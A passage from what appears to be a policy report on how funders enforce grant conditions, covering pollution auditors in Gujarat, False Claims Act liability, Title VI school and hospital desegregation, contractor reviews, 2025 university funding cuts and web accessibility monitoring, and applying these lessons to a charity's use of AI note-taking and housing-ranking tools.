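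In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied who should check compliance. The Indian state of Gujarat required industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but when the researchers had the measurements repeated, the figure was 59%.

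The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives in several ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant had no choice.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They had engineers repeat some of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors partly for accuracy.

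Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then reduced their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show which one mattered most.

In another experiment, run in Gujarat at the same time, the same four economists doubled the rate of government inspections at randomly chosen plants. Compliance rose only slightly. The extra inspections were random, whereas inspectors who chose their own targets had already been visiting the worst polluters.

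The American Single Audit resembles Gujarat's old system more than the reformed one. The recipient chooses and pays its auditor, and the rules list price among the factors to consider. The Single Audit has more safeguards than in Gujarat, since auditors must follow government standards and show clients the results of a peer review, but an auditor who reports too many problems could still lose the client. New York City's employers likewise choose and pay the auditors who test their hiring tools.

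A funder that wanted independent tests of AI could copy the Gujarat design by selecting assessors itself, paying them from a central fund and having someone repeat a sample of their work. The evidence comes from roads and factories, where an engineer can find the right answer by measurement. Whether a housing tool is fair is less clear-cut, so paying assessors for accuracy would be harder.

### When a false promise becomes fraud

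Outside checks depend on finding a breach, but the charity's own caseworkers already know whether they read the notes. The False Claims Act offers them a share of the money if they report a fraud against the government. The Congressional Research Service's *False Claims Act Enforcement Involving Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Programs* (2026) sets out the four things that the government or a whistleblower must prove. Applied to the charity, they are:

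- **A claim:** the charity asked for payment. A request to the county can count if federal money helps to pay it.
- **Falsehood:** the charity said that caseworkers compared the notes with the recordings, and they did not.
- **Knowledge:** the director knew this or recklessly disregarded it. An honest mistake isn't fraud, but deliberately avoiding the truth counts as knowledge.
- **Materiality:** the false statement could naturally have influenced the decision to pay.

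The Act would therefore cover the director described earlier, who suspected that the vendor's test was inadequate and deliberately avoided asking. It can also cover silence about a violation. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a provider can commit fraud by making specific claims about its service without disclosing that it has broken an important requirement.

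Each violation costs between $14,308 and $28,619, plus three times the government's loss. If the charity billed the county monthly for a year, the penalties alone could total about $172,000 to $343,000. The caseworker who reported it would normally receive 15% to 25% of the proceeds if the government took over the case, and 25% to 30% if it did not. Settlements and judgments under the Act exceeded $6.8 billion in the 2025 financial year, mostly from health care. The Justice Department has also used the Act against contractors that misrepresented their cybersecurity.

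A whistleblower who reports a provider that complies only on paper may still lose by failing to prove that the breach was material. In *Escobar* the Court called this test demanding and said that minor breaches do not meet it. Making a requirement an express condition of payment helps to prove materiality but is not conclusive. If the government keeps paying providers that it knows are breaking the requirement, a court will treat that as strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

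A funder's past leniency can thus protect a provider that lies. Suppose HUD learned from several counties that shelters were not checking AI-written notes and paid them all anyway. Our charity could cite those payments in its defence, and a caseworker thinking of reporting the charity might not find a lawyer to take the case.

### The Civil Rights Fraud Initiative

In May 2025 the Justice Department launched the Civil Rights Fraud Initiative, which uses the False Claims Act against recipients of federal money that knowingly violate civil rights law. It focuses on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, many of which the Trump administration regards as illegal discrimination. An executive order in January 2025 had already told agencies to add two terms to every grant. The recipient must agree that obeying anti-discrimination law is material to payment and certify that it runs no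 DEI programme that violates that law.

The administration argues that civil rights law already binds these organisations, and that one that promises to obey it while knowingly breaking it is taking money by deception. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted part of this reasoning when it rejected a free speech challenge to the certification. It held that the term only required recipients to promise to obey the law, and that nobody has a First Amendment right to break it.

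Opponents object that the initiative treats a legal disagreement as fraud. More than 30 cities and counties sued over the terms that HUD and other agencies attached to their grants. The judge found that Justice Department guidance suggested any attempt to improve diversity was illegal, although courts had long allowed measures that do not select people by race. She thought it "untenable" to make grantees certify compliance, under threat of the Act, when the government's reading conflicted with established law. A grantee in that position might drop a lawful programme rather than risk triple damages. In another case, a court found that HUD's grantees could not tell whether even outreach to disadvantaged communities counted as promoting DEI. Both rulings were preliminary, and the government had appealed both.

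By March 2026 there was little sign of results in court. The Justice Department opened 401 investigations under the Act in the 2025 financial year, but it is unclear how many concerned DEI. Its list of representative settlements and judgments for that year included none on DEI or discrimination. A judge refused to let the government revive a whistleblower's case against Harvard, reasoning that a new president's policy was not a change in the law.

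A promise about AI could lead to the same dispute. If the charity had to certify that its ranking tool "does not discriminate", its liability would depend on which test of fairness the government preferred that year. The charity might also see testing as a risk, because a bad result would show that it knew its promise was false. A condition should therefore require the charity to certify something it has done, such as "we tested the tool on last year's applicants and sent the county the results". A caseworker could check whether that was true, and the answer wouldn't change under a new administration.

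### Why AI is harder to see

Predictive policing shows how a funder can attach a civil rights condition to AI and then not check compliance. Police use predictive software to forecast where crimes will happen or who may be involved, often from past police records. If officers patrolled some neighbourhoods more heavily in the past, those records can lead the software to send them back there.

Justice Department grants paid for some of these tools. In January 2024 a group of senators asked the department to pause the funding. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they had found that the department did not check whether grantees' use of AI complied with civil rights laws, which was a condition of the grants. When members of Congress had earlier asked which police forces had bought such tools with its grants, the department could not give them a complete list.

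The Single Audit would not have filled the gap. For the Byrne Justice Assistance Grant, a main source of federal money for local police, auditors following OMB's matrix test costs, equipment, procurement, programme income, reporting and the monitoring of subrecipients, but there are no special tests. An auditor could confirm that a police force had bought its forecasting software properly without checking which streets officers were sent to.

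Funders may also not know where AI is in use, just as New York City lacked a full list of its own tools. Bateyko and Levy cite a 2023 study by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho, who examined an early attempt to list the AI that federal agencies used. Nearly half of the agencies left out known machine-learning uses. The researchers suggested that staff lacked training and resources. Officials also disagree about what counts as AI. A county that asked its charities to list their AI tools would be relying on organisations with far fewer technical staff than a federal agency.

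Even when the funder knows about a tool, a site visit may not reveal what is wrong with it. An inspector at a shelter can see a blocked fire exit, but a biased ranking looks like an ordinary list of names. The bias may appear only when someone compares hundreds of scores with what later happened to the people scored. The vendor can also change the software after the visit, so the funder needs to know when that happens.

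Software can record how people use it, which helps a funder check compliance. The notes tool could log when a caseworker opened a draft, how much of the recording they played, what they changed and when they approved it. If caseworkers typically approved the notes of 40-minute meetings within ten seconds, the county would know that they had not compared the notes with the recordings. A paper file would seldom show that. But logs can mislead, since a caseworker could leave a recording playing while doing something else. The vendor usually holds the logs, so the charity could show them to the county only if its purchase contract gave it a right to them.

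## Civil rights conditions on schools, hospitals and contractors

Checking for breaches achieves little unless the provider needs the money and expects the funder to act. American civil rights conditions have tested both assumptions since 1964. Federal agencies enforced them vigorously for a few years, then for decades rarely cut off money. Since 2025 they have cut off money faster than several courts say the law allows.

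### What Title VI requires

Before 1964 the federal government often funded segregated institutions. The Hill-Burton Act of 1946, which funded much of the country's hospital building, allowed "separate but equal" facilities. Officials approved 89 projects on the understanding that the new hospital would admit only one race (Almond, Chay and Greenstone, 2006, *Civil Rights, the War on Poverty, and Black-White Convergence in Infant Mortality*). Some Kennedy administration officials doubted that they could refuse money to segregated institutions without a new law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Civil Rights at School*.

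Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal financial assistance, and it directs every agency that gives such assistance to write rules and enforce them. An agency can end or refuse funding, or use "any other means authorized by law", which usually means asking the Justice Department to sue. Title VI does not normally apply to government purchases, so a separate order covered contractors.

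Applicants must sign an assurance that they will comply. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Title VI Legal Manual* (2001), if an applicant refuses to sign, an agency can deny it money after a hearing, without having to prove that the applicant discriminates. Pass-through bodies can demand the same assurance from the organisations they fund.

An agency that suspects a breach may also put off its decision on a new application while it investigates. But it generally must complete the full procedure for ending funds before it can withhold payments under an award it has already approved. A funder therefore has the most leverage before the first payment. If the county doubted our charity's ranking tool, it would do best to ask for a test before signing the grant agreement.

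Before ending funds, an agency must follow the steps listed earlier, from notice to a 30-day wait after reporting to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcing the Antidiscrimination Mandates of Title VI and Title IX* (2025), the hearing must lead to an express finding that the recipient broke the rule. Even then, the agency may cut off funds only to the particular programme in which it found discrimination. Congress added these protections because some members feared that officials would abuse the new power.

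### Southern schools and the 1965 money

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court held that segregated public schools were unconstitutional, but ten years later most Southern districts had barely changed. In 1965 Congress created Title I, a large grant for schools with poor children. To receive it, a district had to show the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) that it was desegregating under a court order or a plan that HEW accepted.

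In *Paying for Progress*, Cascio, Gordon and colleagues (2009) estimated how much the money affected desegregation. They couldn't simply compare districts before and after 1965, because the Voting Rights Act and a growing risk of lawsuits were also pushing districts to desegregate. Nor could they simply compare districts with large and small grants, because large grants went to poor districts, which tended to desegregate less for other reasons.

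The grant formula made it possible to avoid both problems. A district's grant was its number of poor children multiplied by half of what its state spent per pupil, so a poor child brought in more money in a state that spent more. The table illustrates this with invented figures for the grant per pupil.

| | State that spends $2,000 per pupil | State that spends $1,600 per pupil |
|---|---|---|
| District where 40% of pupils are poor | $400 | $320 |
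| District where 10% of pupils are poor | $100 | $80 |
| Extra money at stake in the poorer district | $300 | $240 |

If school boards cared about the money, the difference in desegregation between poor and rich districts should vary with the bottom row. Neither poverty alone nor a state's politics would produce that pattern, unless those politics affected rich and poor districts differently. The researchers also calculated each grant from enrolment before 1965. Otherwise, desegregation would itself have changed the grant per pupil when white families left the schools.

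The study covered 916 districts in ten Southern states in the 1966–67 school year. The average district stood to receive $277 per pupil in 2007 dollars, about 17% of what it had been spending. Desegregation counted as "token" if fewer than 2% of a district's Black pupils attended a school with any white pupils. Each extra $100 per pupil made a district about 8 percentage points less likely to stop at token desegregation and about 13 points more likely to have between 2% and 6% of its Black pupils in school with white pupils.

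At that rate, the average grant would have moved about 23 in every 100 districts beyond token desegregation. Moving the average district would have taken about $1,200 per pupil, over 70% of a typical budget. Cascio and colleagues attribute about 36% of the shift away from token desegregation between 1964 and 1966 to the conditional grants. They found no significant link between these grants and desegregation in 1964, before the programme existed, which strengthens the case that the money caused the change.

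Above 6%, the size of the grant made no detectable difference. HEW's guidelines may explain this. In 1965 a district could qualify by transferring a handful of Black pupils to white schools. In 1966 HEW expected districts that had transferred 8% or 9% of their Black pupils to double that share, and those at 4% or 5% to triple it. Most districts had started much lower, so they could satisfy HEW with less than 10%. School boards that responded to the money desegregated about as much as HEW required for them to keep it.

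By 1966 the average district had 18% of its Black pupils in desegregated schools, up from less than 1% in 1964. Districts where the figure was above half tended to be small and mostly white, and in counties that had given few votes to Strom Thurmond, the segregationist candidate for president in 1948. Desegregation was politically easier for those school boards, and they would probably have done it for a smaller grant.

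The money produced some real compliance. A district could not meet the target with documents alone, so some Black children entered white schools. But in a district that stopped at 6%, the other 94% of Black pupils still attended all-Black schools. Similarly, a county that requires one bias test a year should expect the charity to run only one. If the county wants fairer rankings, it has to set a standard for the rankings and raise it over time, as HEW did with its guidelines until 1968.

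HEW lacked the Black enrolment figures it needed to apply its own targets exactly, and in South Carolina it delayed money for only about 28% of the districts that seemed to have fallen short. But HEW reported that by 1966 it had deferred or ended funds for more than 20% of districts across the South. School boards could see other boards losing money, so they had good reason to take the threat seriously.

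The condition also reduced the courts' work. Each extra $100 per pupil in conditional funding in 1966 made a district 6.6 percentage points less likely to be under a court order that year and about 10 points less likely in 1970, although by then districts with more of this funding were no more desegregated than others. The effect on court orders had faded by 1972. Cascio and colleagues estimate that without the conditional money, nearly 28% of districts would have needed court supervision to make the same move beyond token desegregation, about three times the actual share.

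Court orders also gave some districts a way around the funding condition. HEW had to accept a district under a final court order as compliant, and a federal appeals court noted in 1966 that some schools had turned to the courts for that reason. That year the median district under a court order had 2.5% of its Black pupils in desegregated schools, compared with 5.6% for the median district without one. Courts became much stricter after 1968 and achieved far more desegregation than the 1966 grants had. Until then, the condition was only as strong as the court orders HEW had to accept, and a county would have the same problem if it accepted a vendor's bias test without examining it.

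### Hospitals and the Medicare deadline

Hospitals changed much faster than schools. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, was due to start on 1 July 1966 and offered hospitals a large and lasting income. Early that year HEW decided to admit only hospitals that it had certified as complying with Title VI.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 at first changed little by itself. *The Federal Effort to Desegregate Southern Hospitals* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2020) cites a 1965 federal survey of 39 hospitals in Southern and border states, which found that 26 still discriminated. As late as April 1966, officials at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare estimated that only a quarter of Southern hospitals complied with the law.

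The new rule required hospitals to assign patients to rooms, wards and doctors without regard to race, so an inspector could learn a lot about compliance by walking through the building. HEW recruited and trained hundreds of volunteers from its own staff to make these visits. They worked with local activists and Black hospital workers, who knew what happened when no inspector was there. Their knowledge mattered because some hospitals hid their segregation signs behind pictures or posed sham patients in wards to make them look mixed (Sanford 2023, *Conditions of Participation*). Some inspectors faced intimidation and death threats.

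President Johnson told hospital leaders at the White House that they would get no Medicare money unless they complied. HEW also prepared to take Medicare patients to federal hospitals if local ones refused. That plan made the threat more credible because it partly answered the objection that cutting off funds hurts the people a programme serves. Pasachoff also addresses this objection.

By 1 July, HEW considered more than 90% of the nation's hospitals and over 70% of those in the South to be in compliance. By November it had certified more than 7,000 hospitals. Another 214 Southern hospitals chose to stay segregated and give up all federal funding, even though the money was generous and the deadline firm.

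The new practice was limited, and little effort went into maintaining it. HEW dismantled the inspection office within months, and its replacement relied mainly on complaints and made only 300 hospital visits in 1971. In 1973 a witness told Congress that hospitals in the Mississippi Delta moved beds when they knew an inspection was coming, so that their wards looked integrated for a day or two. Wing (1978), a former civil rights official in California's health department, wrote in *Title VI and Health Facilities* that a health facility could usually comply by signing a nondiscrimination form, one of many attached to its funding application.

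GAO examined hospitals in four cities in 1972 and found that open segregation had almost disappeared. But in Atlanta, one public hospital still treated 58% of Black patients in the week GAO studied. Five private hospitals in Atlanta and Birmingham had admitted 12 Black patients and 442 white ones between them. Private hospitals often refused to let Black doctors admit patients, which kept out many of the people those doctors treated. HEW's test dealt with how hospitals assigned the patients they had, so a hospital could pass with hardly any Black patients.

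### Did desegregation save lives?

Economists disagree about whether the hospital campaign reduced deaths among Black infants. Almond and colleagues argue that it did. In early 1960s Mississippi, Black babies older than one month died of pneumonia and diarrhoea at six or seven times the white rate, although hospitals could treat both. From 1966 these deaths fell sharply among Black infants and barely changed among white ones. Black infant deaths fell soon after a hospital in the county gained certification. Almond and colleagues estimate that desegregation enabled 5,000 to 7,000 more Black infants to survive between 1965 and 1975.

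Anderson and colleagues point out that Black infant deaths were already falling before certification. To separate the effect of certification from that trend, researchers need to compare counties with and without a certified hospital in the same year. Most Mississippi counties gained access at nearly the same time, which limits that comparison. Almond and colleagues acknowledged that their result lost statistical significance when they controlled for changes that affected all counties in a given year.

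Anderson and colleagues studied 403 counties in five Deep South states. When they did not compare counties within the same year, they found about 13 fewer Black infant deaths per 1,000 births four or more years after certification. But White infant deaths showed a similar pattern, and the effect on Black infants disappeared when they added that comparison. The largest reduction consistent with their main estimate was less than 3% of the actual fall in Black infant deaths between 1965 and 1973.

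This study also has a weakness, because its comparison depends on the 68 of 403 counties where Black mothers gained access to a certified hospital after 1967. If families in those counties had already started travelling to certified hospitals further away, the study would understate the benefit. Anderson and colleagues also cite a 2008 study by Finkelstein and McKnight, which linked access to a certified hospital in the Mississippi Delta with a 35% fall in pneumonia deaths among older non-white people.

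For infants, the newer study is more convincing because it better separates the campaign's effect from the trend. Hospitals could comply with the condition without improving the outcomes it was ultimately meant to improve. Similarly, every shelter in a county could test its ranking tool and correct the errors, but homeless people might still wait just as long for a home because too few places were vacant.

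### The funder stops acting

The Nixon administration stopped withholding school money over segregation in 1969, but HEW went on finding violations. Black students and others sued to make it act. In *Adams v. Richardson* (1973), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described how HEW had treated providers that it knew were breaking the condition:

- HEW had concluded by early 1970 that ten states ran segregated public universities. Five never sent the desegregation plans it requested. The other five sent unacceptable plans, and HEW had not formally responded to them two to three years later. It took no enforcement action against any of the ten.
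- HEW found that 113 school districts had broken their desegregation plans or were otherwise violating Title VI in 1970–71. About 74 were still violating it, and HEW had started no proceedings against them.
- Some 640 districts were under court orders. HEW accepted their written assurances that they were obeying and did not check.

The ten states and the school districts in violation continued to receive federal money. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) said that it was still negotiating, that desegregating a state's universities was complicated, and that it lacked the staff to monitor districts under court orders. Judge John Pratt held that the time for seeking voluntary compliance had "long since passed". He ordered HEW to begin enforcement against the states within 120 days and against the districts within 60, and to report regularly on its progress for three years.

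The case also showed how slow the legal procedure was. Proceedings generally took a year or more, during which HEW could withhold money only for new programmes. It couldn't recover what it had paid during that time, even if it eventually proved the violation, so a district could gain from delay. The litigation over HEW's enforcement continued until 1990, when a federal appeals court held that Congress had not given private plaintiffs a right to sue the funding agencies in this way.

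Agencies came to rely mainly on negotiated agreements. In the early years, the government ended funding for hundreds of school districts and started proceedings against hundreds more. Such terminations appear to have been rare in the 30 years to 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, though nobody keeps a complete list. The Education Department's Office for Civil Rights investigates complaints and usually settles them by agreement with the school.

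This was partly what Congress intended, since Title VI tells agencies to seek voluntary compliance first. A good agreement can specify what a school must change and let the agency check later. The facts in *Adams* show that HEW knew of violations in the early 1970s and kept paying, so an effective threat can't explain why terminations were rare then, though it could in other periods. A school that has seen nobody lose money for 30 years can negotiate with little fear of the consequences of refusing.

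### Reviews of government contractors

Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965, set a civil rights condition for companies that sold to the government. It banned them from discriminating in employment and required them to take steps to ensure equal opportunity. Labor Department officials could review a contractor's employment records, visit its workplaces and negotiate changes. A contractor that did not comply could ultimately lose its government contracts.

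Alexandra Kalev and Frank Dobbin, in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (2006), compared the effects of these compliance reviews with those of discrimination lawsuits. They tracked who held management jobs in private workplaces over about three decades from the early 1970s, a much better measure of practice than whether a company had a policy. Reviews led to larger and longer-lasting gains for women and Black people than lawsuits did. Kalev and Dobbin argue that this is because a review makes a company change how it hires and promotes people, while a lawsuit mainly makes discrimination more expensive. Reviews became less effective in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration weakened enforcement.

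Officials did not choose companies for review at random, so some of the difference may reflect which companies they chose. Conrad Miller's *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017) avoids part of this problem by following workplaces as they became contractors and as they stopped being contractors. The Black share of employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the five years after a workplace first came under the order, and it kept rising at a similar pace even after the order no longer covered the workplace. The increase was modest, but a company that had complied only to keep its contracts would have had little reason to continue. Miller suggests that some employers had found better ways of screening applicants.

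President Trump revoked the order on 21 January 2025. The document that revoked it also introduced the diversity certification that the government now enforces under the False Claims Act. This replaced a check on whom contractors hired and promoted with a signed promise. Breaking the promise carries a heavier penalty, but the government now learns much less about contractors' hiring and promotion.

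### The university terminations

In 2025 the Trump administration began cutting off universities' research money on a scale not seen in Title VI enforcement for decades. It said they had failed to protect Jewish students from harassment during protests over the war in Gaza. The concern had some basis, since Columbia University's own task force had reported serious antisemitism on campus in 2024. But the administration stopped the money before negotiating, although Title VI requires negotiation first.

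In March 2025 the administration cancelled about $400 million in grants and contracts with Columbia. It then sent a letter listing what the university had to do before the two sides could discuss its funding. The demands included restricting masks, changing student discipline and placing its department of Middle Eastern, South Asian and African studies under outside control for at least five years. Columbia accepted many of them within two weeks, but it appointed a senior official to review the department instead of giving up control.

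In April, Harvard refused a broader set of demands, which covered its governance, hiring and admissions and called for an outside audit of the range of opinions on campus. The same day, the administration froze $2.2 billion in grants and $60 million in contracts.

Several universities made agreements to get their money back:

| University | Money at stake | Payments agreed | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
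| Columbia, July 2025 | About $400 million in cancelled grants, and more that was frozen | $221 million, most of it over three years | An independent monitor; data on admissions |
| Brown, July 2025 | About $510 million | $50 million over ten years to job training in Rhode Island | The government's definitions of male and female in sport and housing |
| Cornell, November 2025 | More than $250 million | $30 million to the government and $30 million for farming research | Data on admissions |
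| Northwestern, November 2025 | About $790 million | $75 million | An end to its 2024 agreement with student protesters |

None of them admitted wrongdoing.

In a lawsuit over Columbia's funding, the government at first relied on grounds other than Title VI enforcement. It argued that it had ended contracts "for convenience" and grants because they no longer served agency priorities, the ground in Part 200 discussed earlier. The Congressional Research Service noted that nobody had tested whether an agency can use that power when its real complaint is discrimination. Under the agencies' own Title VI rules, an order ending funding because of discrimination generally cannot take effect until the agency has completed the required steps.

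Courts that reached the merits mostly ruled against the government. In a case about sex discrimination rules, a federal court in Maine found that the Agriculture Department had probably broken the law by freezing money for school meals because of a dispute over transgender athletes. The department had held no hearing, had not told Congress and had cut a programme in which nobody alleged discrimination. It settled in May 2025 and agreed to follow the required procedure in future.

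In September, Judge Allison Burroughs ruled in Harvard's case that the government had violated the First Amendment and bypassed Title VI's procedure. She found little connection between the affected research and antisemitism, and set aside the cuts. The government appealed in December. In November, Judge Rita Lin barred the administration from using funding cuts to force payments and other concessions from the University of California. The administration had suspended $584 million in grants to the university's Los Angeles campus and proposed a settlement of about $1.2 billion.

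The outcome also depended on who sued. Columbia did not sue, and when unions representing its professors did, a judge dismissed their case because the unions had no standing to challenge the cuts. A provider that depends on a funder may prefer to pay rather than go to court, even when it has a good case.

The bargains show that universities needed the money and that the administration was willing to act, but they are poor evidence that the universities actually complied with civil rights law. The Department of Health and Human Services issued findings against Columbia and Harvard only after the money had stopped, and without the hearing. Because nobody had properly established what the universities were doing wrong, it is hard to tell whether they later stopped.

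An innocent university could also have had good reason to settle. Brown stood to lose $510 million and agreed to spend $50 million. Even if it thought it had only a 10% chance of losing in court, its expected loss would have been $51 million, before counting the cost of closing laboratories while it waited for a ruling. Some terms, such as money for farming research, also had no clear link to the alleged failure to protect Jewish students.

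Some of the changes may still be real, since a university that investigates harassment complaints faster has changed its practice, whatever its motive. Testing this would require measuring how quickly universities handle complaints and how often students face harassment, then comparing universities that lost money with similar ones that did not. Columbia's monitor reports on a narrower question, whether the university keeps its promises. In 1966, by contrast, HEW set one rule for every hospital and sent inspectors to check whether patients of different races shared wards.

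If a county froze our charity's whole grant because it suspected the ranking tool was biased, it could probably make the charity drop the tool within a week. But the county wouldn't learn whether the tool was biased, or whether the caseworkers' own choices were any fairer.

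## Accessibility conditions

Accessibility is easier to check than bias, because anyone with a web browser can test whether a website works without a mouse. An outsider can therefore compare what a provider signs or publishes with what it does. British government testers did this for 1,151 public sector websites between 2022 and 2024. About 85% of the sites had an accessibility statement, and the testers found no faults on ten sites.

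### Section 504 and the web standard

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 forbids disability discrimination in any programme that receives federal money. Congress modelled it on Title VI, and agencies must follow a similar procedure before they can end funding. Back and Cole note that Section 504 also covers how recipients treat their own staff, which Title VI generally does not.

The Act did not say what a school or hospital had to change, and funding recipients were bound by it for nearly four years before HEW issued regulations in April 1977. HEW issued them only after a court had ordered it to act and disabled protesters had occupied its San Francisco offices for more than three weeks.

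The 1977 rules gave each recipient a year to evaluate its own policies, with help from disabled people or their organisations, and to correct what fell short. Recipients with 15 or more employees had to keep a record of the evaluation for three years and let the public see it. Involving disabled people made the evaluation harder to fake than a form that a director fills in alone. But the record contained only the recipient's own account, and the self-evaluation did not require an outsider to check whether a wheelchair user could now get into the building.

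Checkers can test websites more exactly with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), from the international standards body W3C, which break accessibility into criteria that a tester can apply one at a time. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, gives examples in its complaint against a software company, *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc. and accessiBe Ltd*. Visitors must be able to operate everything with a keyboard. Images need a text description that conveys the same information. Tables must be coded so that a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud, can announce the row and column headings.

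The criteria come in three levels, A, AA and AAA. Most laws use AA, which includes everything in A. To conform to AA, a site must meet every applicable criterion at both levels.

### What federal agencies report about themselves

Section 508 of the same Act covers the federal government's own technology, including the websites, documents and software that agencies buy or run. It is not a funding condition, but it shows what happens when agencies assess their own compliance. Each year GSA, the government's purchasing agency, collects and scores their answers.

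In the latest round, GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*, 60 agencies scored as follows on average:

| Area | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Building accessibility into purchasing | 3.44 |
| Building accessibility into policies | 3.04 |
| Testing technology and fixing faults | 2.00 |
| Whether the technology meets the standard | 1.96 |

Agencies did best at writing requirements. Almost half said they nearly always included accessibility in their requests for bids, but only 30% said they nearly always checked what the supplier delivered. GSA found no meaningful link between an agency's purchasing score and whether its technology met the standard, but it found a moderate link between testing and meeting the standard. These results come from 60 agencies assessing themselves, so they are weak evidence of cause, but they fit the view that a written requirement does little unless someone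 checks the result.

GSA did not independently validate the answers, and its scoring may have made agencies that tested less thoroughly look better. An agency that submitted no results for its most viewed pages scored zero for them, but if it submitted results, GSA counted any blank cell as a pass. GSA found that agencies testing a larger share of their technology tended to report lower conformance. Twelve of the 60 agencies had not tested their most viewed public pages, and across the government only 37% of such pages fully met the standard.

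Another 43 agencies did not reply, including the National Council on Disability, which advises the government on disability policy. GSA marks each with an asterisk in a public list.

Government Executive's *Agencies still struggle with online accessibility, GSA says* (2025) reports that conformance fell in the 2024 financial year. Federal News Network's *Five takeaways from GSA’s latest Section 508 assessment* reports that agencies' score for "maturity", which is based on such things as policies and purchasing, rose that year. An agency could thus look better managed while its websites became less accessible. GSA changed the questions for 2025 and warns against comparing that year with earlier ones.

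### What outside testers find in Britain

Regulations from 2018 require most British public bodies to make their websites and apps accessible and to publish a statement that lists any known faults. Schools, nurseries and some other organisations are exempt. The duty is not a funding condition, because it applies whether or not the body has accepted a grant. The government tests the sites itself, and the Government Digital Service's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* (2024) gives the results.

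The Government Digital Service (GDS) compiled lists of public bodies from published data and put most of them in random order. For each site it took the home page, the contact page and a few others, looking especially for forms and PDF documents. Testers ran Axe, a browser tool that detects some faults automatically. They then moved through each page using only a keyboard, and enlarged it to four times its normal size to see whether any text disappeared. GDS tested a further 52 sites, mostly those of larger organisations, in detail against every relevant criterion.

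More than 99% of the sites in the simpler test had faults, and half had 23 or more. None of the 52 sites in the detailed test fully complied. In *Government testing identifies accessibility issues on 99% of public sector websites*, Trendall (2022) reported much the same result from the first round of testing. Existing sites had been required to comply since September 2020.

GDS sent each organisation a list of the faults, normally gave it 12 weeks to fix them, and then checked those faults again. The table shows the effect on the sites in the simpler test.

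| | First test | End of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Site has an accessibility statement | 85% | 97% |
| Statement meets the legal requirements | 8% | 65% |
| Site is acceptable | Under 1% (no faults found) | 70% (faults fixed, or a plan to fix the rest soon) |

The two figures in the last row measure different things. An organisation with a credible plan could count as acceptable while faults remained, so the count of individual faults is stricter. Testers found 26,171 faults, and organisations fixed 13,882 of them. GDS could not recheck 8,596 because the page no longer existed or nobody replied. Organisations had fixed 79% of the faults that GDS could recheck.

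GDS had no comparison group of sites that it tested without telling the owners, so some of these repairs might have happened anyway. Probably not many would have, because the organisations had left the faults in place for years despite a legal duty to fix them, then fixed thousands within months of receiving a list. Follow-up also helped. Only about a third of sites were acceptable at the 12-week check, and the rest of the improvement came after GDS had spent more time writing to the organisations.

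The follow-up covered only the faults on the list, so an organisation could repair the sampled pages and leave hundreds of others alone. To get some idea of the lasting effect, GDS retested a random selection of sites from the 2020–21 round. For 47 of them it could compare two tests of the same kind. The average number of faults per page had dropped from 3.3 to 2.0, but 44 of the 47 sites still had faults. In each round, 23 sites ended up acceptable. Six sites went from acceptable to not acceptable, and six went the other way. GDS says that knowledge of the rules can be lost when staff leave or change jobs. The comparison is rough because GDS had changed its methods between the rounds and some organisations had redesigned their sites.

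The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the rules in England, Scotland and Wales, may contact organisations that ignore GDS or leave most faults unfixed. From January 2022 it wrote to 93 bodies in England and Wales, setting out its powers and asking what they had done. It secured compliance from 66 without formal action, and the other cases were still open when GDS reported.

European Union countries have similar duties under the Web Accessibility Directive. Each has a monitoring body that reports to the European Commission every three years. Ireland's is the National Disability Authority, as its *Summary of Ireland's Monitoring 2022-2024* explains. The national bodies choose their own samples and tools within common rules, so their results don't combine easily into one European failure rate to compare with the British one.

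### The statement and the widget

Some of the British statements are clear cases of paper compliance. GDS found organisations that had copied the government's sample statement without replacing the example text with their own details. Other statements left out faults that the testers found within a few pages, or promised repairs by dates that had already passed. Such statements would mislead disabled visitors who relied on them.

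Some organisations claimed the exemption for "disproportionate burden" without doing the required assessment. The regulations excuse a body from a repair that would cost too much, but only if it has first assessed the cost against the benefit to users.

A provider can also buy a product that makes its site compliant only on paper. accessiBe sold accessWidget, an overlay, which is a plug-in that adjusts how a page appears in the visitor's browser, for example by enlarging text, without permanently changing the site's code. According to the FTC's complaint, accessiBe claimed that one line of code would meet 30% of the WCAG requirements immediately and that its AI would handle the other 70% within 48 hours. The plan for small sites cost $490 a year.

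The FTC alleged that accessiBe's product in some cases failed to make basic elements such as menus, headings, tables and images accessible. It also alleged that the company had paid for reviews that looked independent, and had sometimes asked the reviewers to leave out any sign of the payment. In April 2025 the FTC approved a settlement that required accessiBe to pay $1 million and barred it from claiming, without evidence, that its automated products can make any website compliant. Because accessiBe settled, no court tested the allegations.

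Not every customer meant to comply only on paper. The seller misled any clinic that believed its advertisement, although an employee could have found the problem in a few minutes by trying to use the site with a keyboard. The order binds the seller but does not repair the customers' websites, so a clinic that bought the plug-in still has to meet its own duties.

The FTC could challenge accessiBe's claim because WCAG sets out what a compliant page must do. The FTC would have a much harder time disproving a vendor's claim that our charity's ranking tool is fair.

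### The deadlines that moved

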